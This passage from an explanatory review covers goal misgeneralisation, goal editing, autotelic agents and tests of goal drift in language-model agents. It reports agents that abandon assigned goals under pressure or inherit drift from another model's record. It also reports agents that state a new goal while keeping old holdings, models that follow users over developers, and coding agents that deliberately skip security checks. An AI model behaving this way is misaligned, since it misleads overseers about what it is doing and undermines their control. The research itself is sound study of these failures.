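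When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced the right goal only if about 10% of the levels were distinguishing ones. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training succeeded with 1%. The third environment had keys and chests. Training levels usually had more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense, but an agent that learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting them when there were few chests to open.

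The regret-based methods did not always work. Regret depends on the best possible score in a level, which the practical version estimated as the best score the agent had achieved there. In the keys-and-chests world, an agent that had never done well in the rare levels therefore appeared to have little regret in them. The adversary then avoided the levels it should have chosen, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best scores exactly, the editing method was robust in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. With no distinguishing levels to start from, it succeeded only if its edits could create some.

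Both theorems assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If the designers never considered levels with cheese outside the corner, their reward may be wrong in those levels, and minimax training would then teach the agent to follow the wrong reward.

### Looking for a goal to edit

If an agent stores its goal in one place, it might be possible to edit the goal directly without changing anything else. Brown and Young cite work by Mini and colleagues (2023), who found circuits related to motivation in a maze-solving agent. They could change where the agent went by altering its internal representation of a feature that had come to stand in for the goal.

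A researcher later tried this on a more complicated agent, a network of about 5 million weights that the researcher trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The researcher then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activity, to detect which goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's current state, because the state often makes the sensible next goal obvious. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

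Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as killing cows, and copied the changed weights into the original. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, was enough for the original to do as well as the specialised copy. But each goal had its own set of weights, and the researcher found no single set that could be edited to give the agent whichever goal was chosen.

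The most natural interpretation is that this agent has many learned reactions, such as going for coal when coal is near, and that the strength of each can be adjusted separately. There would then be no single goal to edit. The evidence is limited, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form and this was a preliminary study of one agent. The interpretation does match Brown and Young's finding that an agent's preferences are spread over features and accumulate over training. An operator who edits one reaction in such an agent has to check what behavior the other reactions will produce instead.

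### Two things that have to generalise

For an agent to change its goal reliably, both the new goal and the rule it uses to decide when to change goals have to carry over to new situations. Suppose a delivery robot is taught that "urgent" means before noon, but all the urgent parcels in training were small. It may have learned to deliver small parcels before noon. Suppose also that the owner made every legitimate change to the robot's orders in person. The robot may have learned to take new orders from the owner, or from anyone who gives them in person.

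These failures can combine, and neither has to appear during training. If the robot recognises a legitimate change in 90% of new buildings, and then adopts the intended goal in 90% of those cases, it reaches the right goal through the right process in only 81% of new buildings.

The arithmetic from the corner and cheese example also applies to rules for changing goals. If only 1% of training lifetimes contain a legitimate change of orders, a robot that ignores all changes loses about 0.01 in average value. If another 1% contain an order from someone with no authority, a robot that obeys everybody loses about the same. Ordinary training therefore only weakly favors a robot that can tell the two apart. An adversary that searched for high regret would select both kinds of lifetime, but only if the designers could specify, for each one, whether the robot should have changed its goal.

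When an agent does the wrong thing after a change of orders, an experimenter can find out why by training a second agent on the new goal from the start. If the second agent also goes wrong in the new building, the goal doesn't generalise. If the second agent does well, the first either failed to recognise that its goal should change or kept some of its old goal, like the agents that went from diamonds to crosses.

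## Experiments with agents that set their own tasks

In the experiments on generalisation, people chose the agents' training goals, whereas autotelic agents are built to set their own tasks. This is useful in environments with millions of possible tasks, since most are too easy, too hard or impossible, and nobody could sort them by hand. Researchers have also given language-model agents no task and recorded what they did.

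### Choosing goals by learning progress

An autotelic agent repeats the same loop:

1. It proposes a goal, by picking one from a set or writing a new one.
2. It estimates how much the goal is worth pursuing now.
3. It attempts the goal.
4. It judges whether the attempt succeeded.
5. It updates its skills and its estimates.

Step 2 needs some standard of worth. An agent that looked for goals of medium difficulty could waste its time calling coin tosses, because it would succeed half the time however long it practised. Learning progress avoids this problem by measuring improvement. If $P_t(g)$ is the agent's chance of achieving goal $g$ after $t$ episodes of training, its learning progress over $k$ further episodes of practice is

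$$LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g)$$

The agent can't know this in advance, so it usually assumes that its recent improvement will continue. Suppose a delivery robot has measured its success at three tasks before and after some practice:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride the lift | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Open a heavy door | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
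| Climb the stairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks the door because it has little left to learn about the lift and practice on the stairs has achieved nothing. If it instead divided its time in proportion to learning progress, it would spend about 94% on the door, 6% on the lift and none on the stairs.

A task can score zero, though, either because the robot can never do it, as with stairs for a robot on wheels, or because the robot could learn it but has not yet succeeded once. Designers therefore make the agent choose some goals at random. If a fifth of its choices were random, the robot would still try the stairs about 7% of the time. Many systems also ignore the sign of the change, so that the agent also practises tasks it is getting worse at. If success with the lift fell from 0.95 to 0.75, the lift would score 0.20 and the robot would go back to practising it.

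Once the robot has mastered the door, its learning progress there falls to zero and it switches to another goal. This is goal selection, even though it looks to an observer like abandoning a goal, because the robot still ranks goals by learning progress.

### MAGELLAN: predicting one's own progress

Measuring progress is easy with three tasks but takes a great many test episodes with thousands. Testing an agent once on each of 25,000 goals after every 1,000 training episodes would take 25 times as many episodes as the training itself. An agent can avoid this testing by recording its results only on the goals it practises, but then it learns nothing about the others. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language-model agent to predict its own success.

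Gaven and colleagues tested it in Little-Zoo, a text game in which a goal combines an instruction with a list of the objects present. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion, which takes at least ten actions. If the scene contains no water, this goal is impossible. The game allows about 20 million combinations of instructions and objects. In the sets of goals they drew, 80% were impossible, 16% involved only picking something up, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

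The agent was a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million weights, which reinforcement learning trained on its successes and failures. A separately adapted copy of the model read each goal and estimated the agent's chance of success, $C(g)$. The outcomes of recent attempts trained this estimator, and the program kept its older versions. Learning progress was the gap between the estimates of the present version and an older one:

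$$ALP(g) = \left|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)\right|$$

Because the model can learn to represent similar goals similarly, success at growing carrots can also raise the estimate for cucumbers. The agent chose goals in proportion to this score, and the share of random choices fell from 100% to 20% during training.

Gaven and colleagues considered four other ways of estimating progress. Two stop training to test the agent, one on every goal and the other on samples from expert-defined groups of goals. The other two use only the results of practice, one for single goals and the other for expert-defined groups. The methods that stop for tests needed too many resources for the main comparison, so they compared MAGELLAN with the two practice-based methods and with choosing goals at random. Each method had 25,000 goals, 500,000 episodes and eight runs.

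MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to reach 90% success in every category of possible goal. The agent that tracked each goal separately tended to get stuck on one category before moving to the next, and it never mastered the carnivore goals. The agent with expert-defined groups learned fastest, but it had a large advantage because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which it could quickly learn to avoid.

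The estimates also carried over to goals the agent had never seen. MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for expert groups and 0.53 for single-goal tracking, which predicted failure on any new goal. MAGELLAN did worse on unseen carnivore goals, where its predictions were off by 0.30 and tended to be too high.

In a further test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals during training. If the agent was making progress on carnivore goals at the time, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar, and the agent kept improving. If the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and the agent found its next learnable goals sooner with expert-defined goal groups than with MAGELLAN.

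MAGELLAN gives an agent a good basis for changing what it practises, and that basis stays fairly reliable on new goals. But the agent can't change the set of goals, the test of success or the rule that favours progress. Gaven and colleagues caution against applying their results to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used a small model in a simple game.

Some researchers replace the formula with a language model's judgement of which problems are interesting, assuming that the model has learned a sense of this from human writing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) notes that nobody had checked this assumption by comparing models directly with people. Its controlled experiment found that the two select goals differently.

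### Language models with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its input for the next. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

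Szeider found three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project and worked through it, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Project | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
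| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent designed a variant of ant-colony algorithms in which the ants also leave a trail that repels others. It could not run the simulation it wrote, but it found four bugs by working through the code. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its memory instead. After that, it predicted only the type of action it would take.

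The agents were following instructions when they kept busy, because the prompt described them as designed for continuous exploration and told them to choose what to explore. The prompt doesn't explain why GPT-5 started projects while Opus wrote philosophy. Szeider thinks the most likely cause is training on human text, and doesn't claim that the models are self-aware. Three runs per model, all with one prompt, are too few to establish a fixed tendency. Szeider set the randomness of the models' output low or at zero wherever the settings listed it, which may have made repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 showed all three patterns with it at zero.

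In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent directly to invent tasks. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and gave it tools for reading and writing files. The agent had to propose a task if the user supplied none, and it could change or replace any task the user supplied. The study is qualitative, and they don't report the number of runs.

When it set its own tasks, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a palindrome checker, all common exercises in the text that such models train on. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. If it did not record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same task in the next run. It chose the most varied tasks when Nachkov and colleagues told it to store each task with its actions and the outcome.

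*Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) presents a more elaborate system with modules for memory, self-assessment and intrinsic motivation. Sun, Hong and Zhang tested one agent in a simulated web browser. They describe a 24-hour deployment but report results over 36 hours. Between hours 12 and 18, when the simulated user was idle, the agent carried out 13 tasks it had set itself, such as reading documentation and reorganising its memory. Its first-attempt success rate on hard tasks rose from 20% to 60% over the whole period.

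Sun and colleagues had given Sophia a lifelong goal, to become a knowledgeable and trustworthy desk companion, and five principles it could not alter. Every task it set itself referred to at least one of them. The researchers call the test a small pilot. They didn't name the underlying language model or run versions with parts removed, so nobody can tell which part, if any, caused the improvement. A similar demonstration in *GenericAgent* (2026) started after the user had been away for half an hour. That agent also picked its own tasks, but from built-in routines and under a policy set in advance.

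### Larger tests without a task

The most similar large-scale test since then found much less activity. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. Across 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, they used three open-ended prompts, including "Do what you want." Only the agent could change the files, so no outside event could have prompted an action.

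The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or chose a task for themselves in only 18.7%. The latter figure was similar in 750 earlier runs in a nearly empty folder, at 16.0%. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary, the agents produced something in 86.0% of runs. In about a third of the open-ended runs with records, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one.

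Results varied more between models than between prompts. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but most of its files contained only boilerplate, so a high rate of activity can be a poor sign of purpose.

Both this study and Szeider's tested Claude Sonnet 4. It was active throughout Szeider's three runs, but in Kozachek and Srivastava's nearly empty folder it produced a file or chose a task in only 10.7% of runs. These results may be compatible, because Szeider instructed the model to find something to explore and counted reflection as an activity. They show that a model's apparent initiative depends heavily on the set-up and on what the researcher counts.

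Two other studies suggest reasons for low initiative. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore three environments without a task. Open-source models explored little, and reinforcement learning on assigned tasks could make agents explore less. In *OpenLife* (2026), agents rarely started anything on their own. Their software's default prompt had included a statement that they had no independent goals, which the researchers later removed.

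### Thirty hours on an island

Kozachek and Srivastava mostly used small or older models. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, in a richer environment. Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared each agent's context but kept its files. The agents had no assigned goal, though a file described them as curious and easily bored.

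The agents built towers, spelled out names in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and tested how far they could throw things. They started from the same state, but their histories diverged. One agent spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground and never climbed onto a raised platform.

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent one-hour tasks and compared the results with those of 13 agents that had no experience of the island. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new ones. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. The model's weights had not changed, so the agents must have carried their skills in their files. One agent's files mentioned a technique for making extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of it, the average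 number of towers that agent built fell from six to two.

The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased the note. An agent that chooses its own goals may never discover such an error, because a false belief about what is possible can keep it from trying.

In one episode, an agent went beyond choosing its next activity. It had celebrated a record of 50 juggling cycles, but when it checked the timings, it found that the cube had never really left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under a stricter rule. This changed step 4 of the autotelic loop, the test of success, for a goal the agent had set itself. The episode is weak evidence of goal replacement, because the change could still count as measuring the old goal of juggling more accurately.

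### Whose goals are they?

The main objection to calling any of this self-generated motivation comes from Nachkov and colleagues, who argue that an agent may invent its immediate tasks, but its implementation and prompt always constrain them, even if the prompt asks only for long-term creative impact. Each of these cases fits the objection: MAGELLAN follows its designers' formula, Sophia refers back to five fixed principles, and the agents on the island had a file with instructions to be curious. Even without a prompt, an agent's training data would still constrain its tasks.

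The usual reply, which applies to learned rewards too, is that human drives also come from outside, through evolution and upbringing. On this view, what matters is whether an agent can evaluate and revise the goals it already has.

The reply shows that origin alone does not settle the matter. But a prompt differs from an upbringing in that its writer can keep changing it while the agent runs. If the agent on the island stopped being curious as soon as someone deleted a line from its prompt, its curiosity would depend on that person in a way that an adult's curiosity does not depend on a parent.

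Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a standard for evaluating one's own goals. Frankfurt distinguishes a desire to do something from a desire about which desires to have. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt reserves "person" for beings that care which of their desires they act on, and calls those that don't care wantons.

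By Frankfurt's standard, MAGELLAN resembles a wanton, because it ranks its goals but has nothing that evaluates the ranking. Sophia comes closer in form, since it judges its tasks against its principles and adjusts the balance between external and internal rewards. But its designers supplied those principles and made them permanent. Frankfurt's standard concerns how desires are arranged, so a designer could satisfy it by installing a desire together with approval of that desire. Requiring the agent to choose its own standard of approval doesn't solve this, because it would need a further standard to make that choice. People face the same regress, which suggests treating self-generated motivation as a matter of degree.

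Asking the agent won't settle how far it has got, and tests of behaviour are more promising. Szeider had each of the six models rate the records of all 18 runs on a ten-point scale of inner experience, as if the records were its own. The models' ratings agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.23, and the same record could receive anything from 1 to 9. These ratings concern experience, not approval of goals, but they show how much a model's description of inner experience can depend on which model writes it.

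### Tests of self-generated motivation

One test is whether an agent persists with a goal when nobody prompts it. A language model computes only when software calls it, so a strict version of this test is impossible. On the island, the program sent an automatic request to continue whenever an agent stopped, and agents sometimes answered with a single full stop and did nothing. Researchers can still check whether an agent returns to a goal without a reminder after an interruption. The agent that laid out pictures did this, making a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. After each reset, it consulted its files to find a shape it had not yet built.

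A goal that belongs to the agent should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Kozachek and Srivastava partly tested this by adding a prompt that asked agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Across the nine models they could compare directly, 19% of runs with this prompt produced something, against 17% with the open-ended prompts. The rates for individual models changed with the wording, and also between repeated runs. These figures measure how often agents acted, but the test requires checking whether they chose the same goals. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file about curiosity, but they also shortened the system prompt, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

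The agent should revise its goals when it has a good reason to. Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose more novel tasks after a user asked for them, but it didn't store the request and soon lost it. In one of Szeider's runs, the operator questioned a link that Opus had drawn between its own nature and a theorem in logic. Opus conceded that the link was more aesthetic than rigorous and turned to scientific theories. Neither study compared good reasons with bad ones, so an agent that accepted any suggestion would have done just as well. To test for the difference, an experimenter could tell some agents that the island has too few cubes for the tower they are planning, tell others that the tower's name has an unlucky number of letters, and check whether only the first group changes its plans.

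The remaining test is whether an agent will give something up for its goal, and none of these experiments included it. On the island, an experimenter could take ten minutes from an agent's hour for each cube it adds to a tower, then increase the deduction until the agent stops. Repeating this with a tower that a user had asked for would show whether the agent gives up more for its own goal than for an assigned one. Willingness to make sacrifices would not be enough to make the agent reliable, because an agent that will sacrifice anything for a goal will also keep a goal that it should drop.

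## Tests of whether language-model agents hold and switch goals

An agent is unreliable if it never drops a goal or if it drops one whenever somebody complains. According to *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), a language model should push back against instructions that would lead to a bad outcome, but doing so makes it harder to correct or stop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one.

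Researchers need to test whether an agent can change its goal as well as keep it, because an agent that only repeated its past actions would pass every test of keeping a goal without being able to change it. Language models suit these tests because an experimenter can write the goal into the prompt, apply pressure that doesn't justify changing it, and then change the goal in a way the agent should accept.

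### A fund manager with two possible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the investments of an imaginary hedge fund. The system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions and precedes the conversation, gave the agent the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, representing one quarter, the agent received a budget and accurate forecasts, and could look up emissions and trade stocks. The profitable stocks were not the clean ones, so the agent could not serve both goals.

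The researchers were looking for goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal. They applied four kinds of pressure:

- news that the fund was struggling or its competitors were doing well;
- emails from unhappy investors and employees;
- distracting technical questions;
- good news about the fund's new direction, once the agent had started to drift.

None of these messages told the agent to change its goal, so by the standard of the system prompt it should have carried on.

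In other runs, the agent had to switch goals. Its instructions were to pursue profit until the fund held $5 billion in assets, then to cut emissions and sell the fund's high-emission stocks. It had to check the fund's size itself to know when to switch. This is goal selection, because the prompt set out both stages in advance and presented profit as a means to the environmental goal.

Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its goal, and $\psi$ the share of its final portfolio that is still in stocks bought for the temporary goal. The subscript $e$ marks the run under test, and $b$ marks a baseline run with no pressure and no temporary goal:

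$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

If an agent invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift by action is 0.2. If it ends with 30% of its portfolio in the old stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline, its drift by inaction is 0.25.

The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now old models, with 20 random seeds. With a plain prompt, drift by action under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only" goal and included an instruction to ignore the other.

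The agents had difficulty switching goals even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly by inaction after the longest temporary phase, 64 steps. In general, the agents were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent can keep its goal under pressure by repeating its earlier actions, but to switch goals it must act differently from everything in its record.

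### Drift inherited from a weaker model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two were run with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o-mini was kept for comparison. The stock-trading experiments generally used 10 random seeds, which determined the available stocks and the messages the agent received.

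Their measure describes the portfolio at a single step $t$:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the amount in stocks that serve the rival goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. If 70 of 100 units are in stocks that serve the assigned goal and 30 are in the others, drift is $0.5 - 0.5 \times (70-30)/100 = 0.3$. Drift ranges from 0, when the whole budget serves the assigned goal, to 1, when it all serves the rival goal. An agent that has drifted can bring its score back to 0 by correcting its portfolio.

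Given profit as their goal and pressured to go green for 30 steps, the newer models showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over for 10 steps after a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, generally made the drift worse. In one transcript, Qwen3 praised a renewable-energy holding for "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", although its only goal was profit. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini pursued it consistently.

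A developer who tested Qwen3 only on its own record would therefore have overestimated its reliability in a system where agents hand work to one another. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the context that an agent receives in such systems. But their takeover test under pressure used a single drifting run, so it doesn't show how often other records would have the same effect.

### Agents that name the new goal but keep the old stocks

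In their goal-switching runs, Menon and colleagues told the agent to cut emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes of CO₂ a quarter, then switch immediately to pursuing profit. The first phase lasted 16 or 32 steps and the second 10. As before, the agent got no signal when it was time to switch. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most drifted little afterwards. The main exceptions were Qwen3 and both versions of Claude.

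One Qwen3 run shows how an agent can fail after recognising the switch. The model wrote that profit was now its sole objective and named two poorly performing stocks as prime candidates for sale. It then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, even though its prompt instructed it to invest the entire budget, including existing investments, in stocks that suited the current phase.

The newer models did worse when GPT-4o-mini had carried out the first phase and the next 10 steps. Only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently reduced drift to zero within 10 steps after a 16-step first phase, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-step one. Most of the others stated the right goal and spent each new budget on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the green ones.

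Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent starts the profit phase with 100 units of green stocks and receives 10 units of new money in each of 10 quarters. If it invests all the new money in profitable stocks and sells nothing, it ends with 100 units of each. Ignoring price changes, its drift is 0.5 on Menon and colleagues' measure. On Arike and colleagues' measures, against a perfect baseline, its drift would be 0 for action and 0.5 for inaction. Anyone who checked only the agent's statements and recent purchases would think it had switched completely.

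In the goal-reversal runs, a model pursued profit for 15 steps under a prompt that did not announce a change of goal. The researchers then rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions, and the model continued for 10 more steps. They counted the new goal as adopted if average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8 over those 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the thinking version of Claude usually did. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit.

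Those two models had also barely drifted under pressure. Their failure to accept a new goal suggests that some of their apparent steadiness was inertia, which a pressure test alone could not have revealed.

In the reversal test, the researchers edited the original prompt instead of sending a new message, so the model saw a record that contradicted its instructions, with no sign that the instructions had changed. In one run, the thinking version of Claude concluded that it had been violating its mandate all along. The test therefore shows whether a model follows its current instructions over a contrary record. A model that fails it might still accept a change that its operator announces and explains.

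### Clearer instructions, conflicting instructions and a hospital queue

Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues again tested models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, comparing their usual prompt with one that left out the sentence about reinvesting existing holdings. GPT-5-mini struggled without that sentence but followed the goal consistently when it was included. Including it helped the other models slightly or made little difference, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drifted marginally more.

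Another experiment tested whether models rank a developer's instructions above a user's. The system prompt set the profit goal, and a user message immediately afterwards told the agent to minimise emissions instead. The agent faced no other pressure. A run counted as following the system prompt if average drift stayed below 0.2 over 10 steps.

| Model | Adopted a reversed system goal | Followed the system prompt over the user |
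|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | reliably | in all runs |
| Qwen3-235B | no | next best after the GPT-5 models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | reliably | rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | no | rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | usually | more often than the standard version |

A firm ranking of instructions does not appear to be enough to prevent drift, since Qwen3 had one and still resisted GPT-4o-mini's record less well than expected. The Gemini models adopted a new system goal readily but abandoned it when a user asked for something else. They seem to respond to new instructions without distinguishing well between the people who give them.

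Menon and colleagues then used an emergency-room task, in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. The agent also received messages about deaths and bad publicity, which put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Drift was the number of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order divided by the total number of such pairs. For example, two insured and two uninsured patients form four pairs. If the queue runs insured, uninsured, insured, uninsured, one pair is in the wrong order and drift is 0.25.

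Over 45 steps and five seeds, most newer models resisted the pressure, though the standard version of Gemini and the thinking version of Claude drifted. Takeovers did less harm than in the stock-market task. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had worked under pressure, only Qwen3 showed notable remaining drift. When they took over after it had been through a change of goal, only Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini failed to recover completely. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task most likely explains the difference between the two settings, but differences in the length of the runs or the models' own values could also explain it.

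The emergency room also shows a problem with the measure, which counts treating a dying uninsured patient first as drift. That is correct if the only question is whether the agent followed its prompt. But reliable goal modification also requires someone to decide whether the assigned goal was worth following, which the formula can't do.

### Why agents drift

Arike and colleagues favour pattern-matching as the explanation for drift, meaning that a model continues the behaviour it finds in its context. They first ruled out distance from the prompt as the main cause, because agents mostly drifted much less when the temporary phase was replaced with equally long filler that repeated one token. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies replaced. This second result is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not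 statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies random text can't use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without adopting the rival goal.

The takeover experiments are better evidence, because the same model behaved differently when it continued another model's record. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) supports the imitation explanation with an analysis of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. It found that models attend strongly to their own previous responses and tend to imitate them, more so in longer contexts. But a model that takes over from GPT-4o-mini also inherits its portfolio, so some of the remaining drift is a failure to correct inherited holdings, and only new purchases of the wrong stocks clearly show imitation.

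A language model might also infer the wrong goal from its history, much as an RL² agent uses its history as evidence about which task it faces. Suppose the prompt gives a model odds of 1,000 to 1 that its goal is profit, and each green purchase in its record is 1.3 times as likely if the goal is low emissions than if it is profit. After 16 purchases the odds still favour profit by about 15 to 1, but after 30 they favour low emissions by about 2.6 to 1. This explanation fits the Qwen3 run whose output mentioned a commitment to sustainability, but not the models that named the right goal and kept the old stocks, since their beliefs about the goal were correct.

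Values learned in training are another cause. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row. The agents had a standing instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. The researchers ran each experiment 10 times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

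When GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check for speed, its rate of deliberate violations under pressure rose from zero to 100% by the ninth request. It showed no comparable drift when told to keep the check. GPT-5 mini and Haiku also drifted readily towards privacy but hardly at all away from it, whereas Grok drifted away from privacy.

Pattern-matching can't explain how this drift began, because GPT-5 mini was complying at the start, but it could have helped the violations spread. Drift caused by pattern-matching also calls for different precautions from drift caused by the model's values. Clearing old actions from the context should reduce imitation, but it wouldn't change the model's values, which anyone who can edit the code could exploit by inventing a security concern. The evidence covers three models, small codebases and three pairs of values that all involve safety.

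Drift can also arise without outside pressure, from the way a large job is divided. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent assigned to check answers may reject good ones because it accepts only those that are beyond doubt.

### Newer models and users who change their minds

Later tests have focused on legitimate goal changes by users. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) uses 315 banking, retail and airline tasks in which the customer's goal shifts during the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) converts ordinary test problems into conversations in which the user adds details, corrects them or moves to a related task. Each conversation ends with the original problem, so the original answer key still applies.

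GPT-5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six changes. Task switches reduced accuracy more than corrections did, to 87.5% after two switches compared with 97.0% after two corrections alone. When GPT-5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 89% of the time after one switch and 82% after two. Even when every turn restated the user's current request in full, GPT-5.5 scored 75% on database queries with task switches, up from 65% without the restatements but below the 80% it scored when it received the whole problem at once.

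*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether withdrawn requests keep influencing an agent. A simulated user might ask for one programming language and then another, or impose a condition and later drop it. The researchers kept a withdrawn condition in the test only if obeying it would change the result. When the user made the most changes, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 completed fully correctly fell from 59.2% to 18.4%, and GPT-5.4's share fell from 60.8% to 22.4%. All eight models tested performed worse.

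Changes to the requirements lowered scores more than the length of the conversation did. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.469 for conversations with changes, and 0.734 for conversations with the same number of turns but no changes. Zhang and colleagues also built a program that keeps an explicit list of the requirements still in force and removes conclusions based on withdrawn ones. It raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfect list raised it to 0.549, which closed less than half of the gap to the single-message score. Recaps that use a similar amount of computation may work as well as the list, since the differences between them were too uncertain to tell.

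These results resemble the unsold stocks. An agent that changes its goal also has to find and undo what it did for the old one, as a web-browsing test shows. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents partway through tasks on simulated websites. One agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed attempt, the agent could acknowledge the new starting point, but it left the old one in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. A successful agent edited the field, recalculated the route and answered.

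These benchmarks reward an agent for following the user's latest message, which counts as failure in Menon and colleagues' test of conflicting instructions. Both scoring rules can be right, because a user may be entitled to change a restaurant booking but not a fund's investment mandate. But a model could do well on these benchmarks by always obeying the latest message, since neither Tack and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include requests that the agent should refuse. A stricter test would send the same request from people with different authority and check whether the agent changes its goal only for those entitled to change it.

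### Goals that nobody assigned

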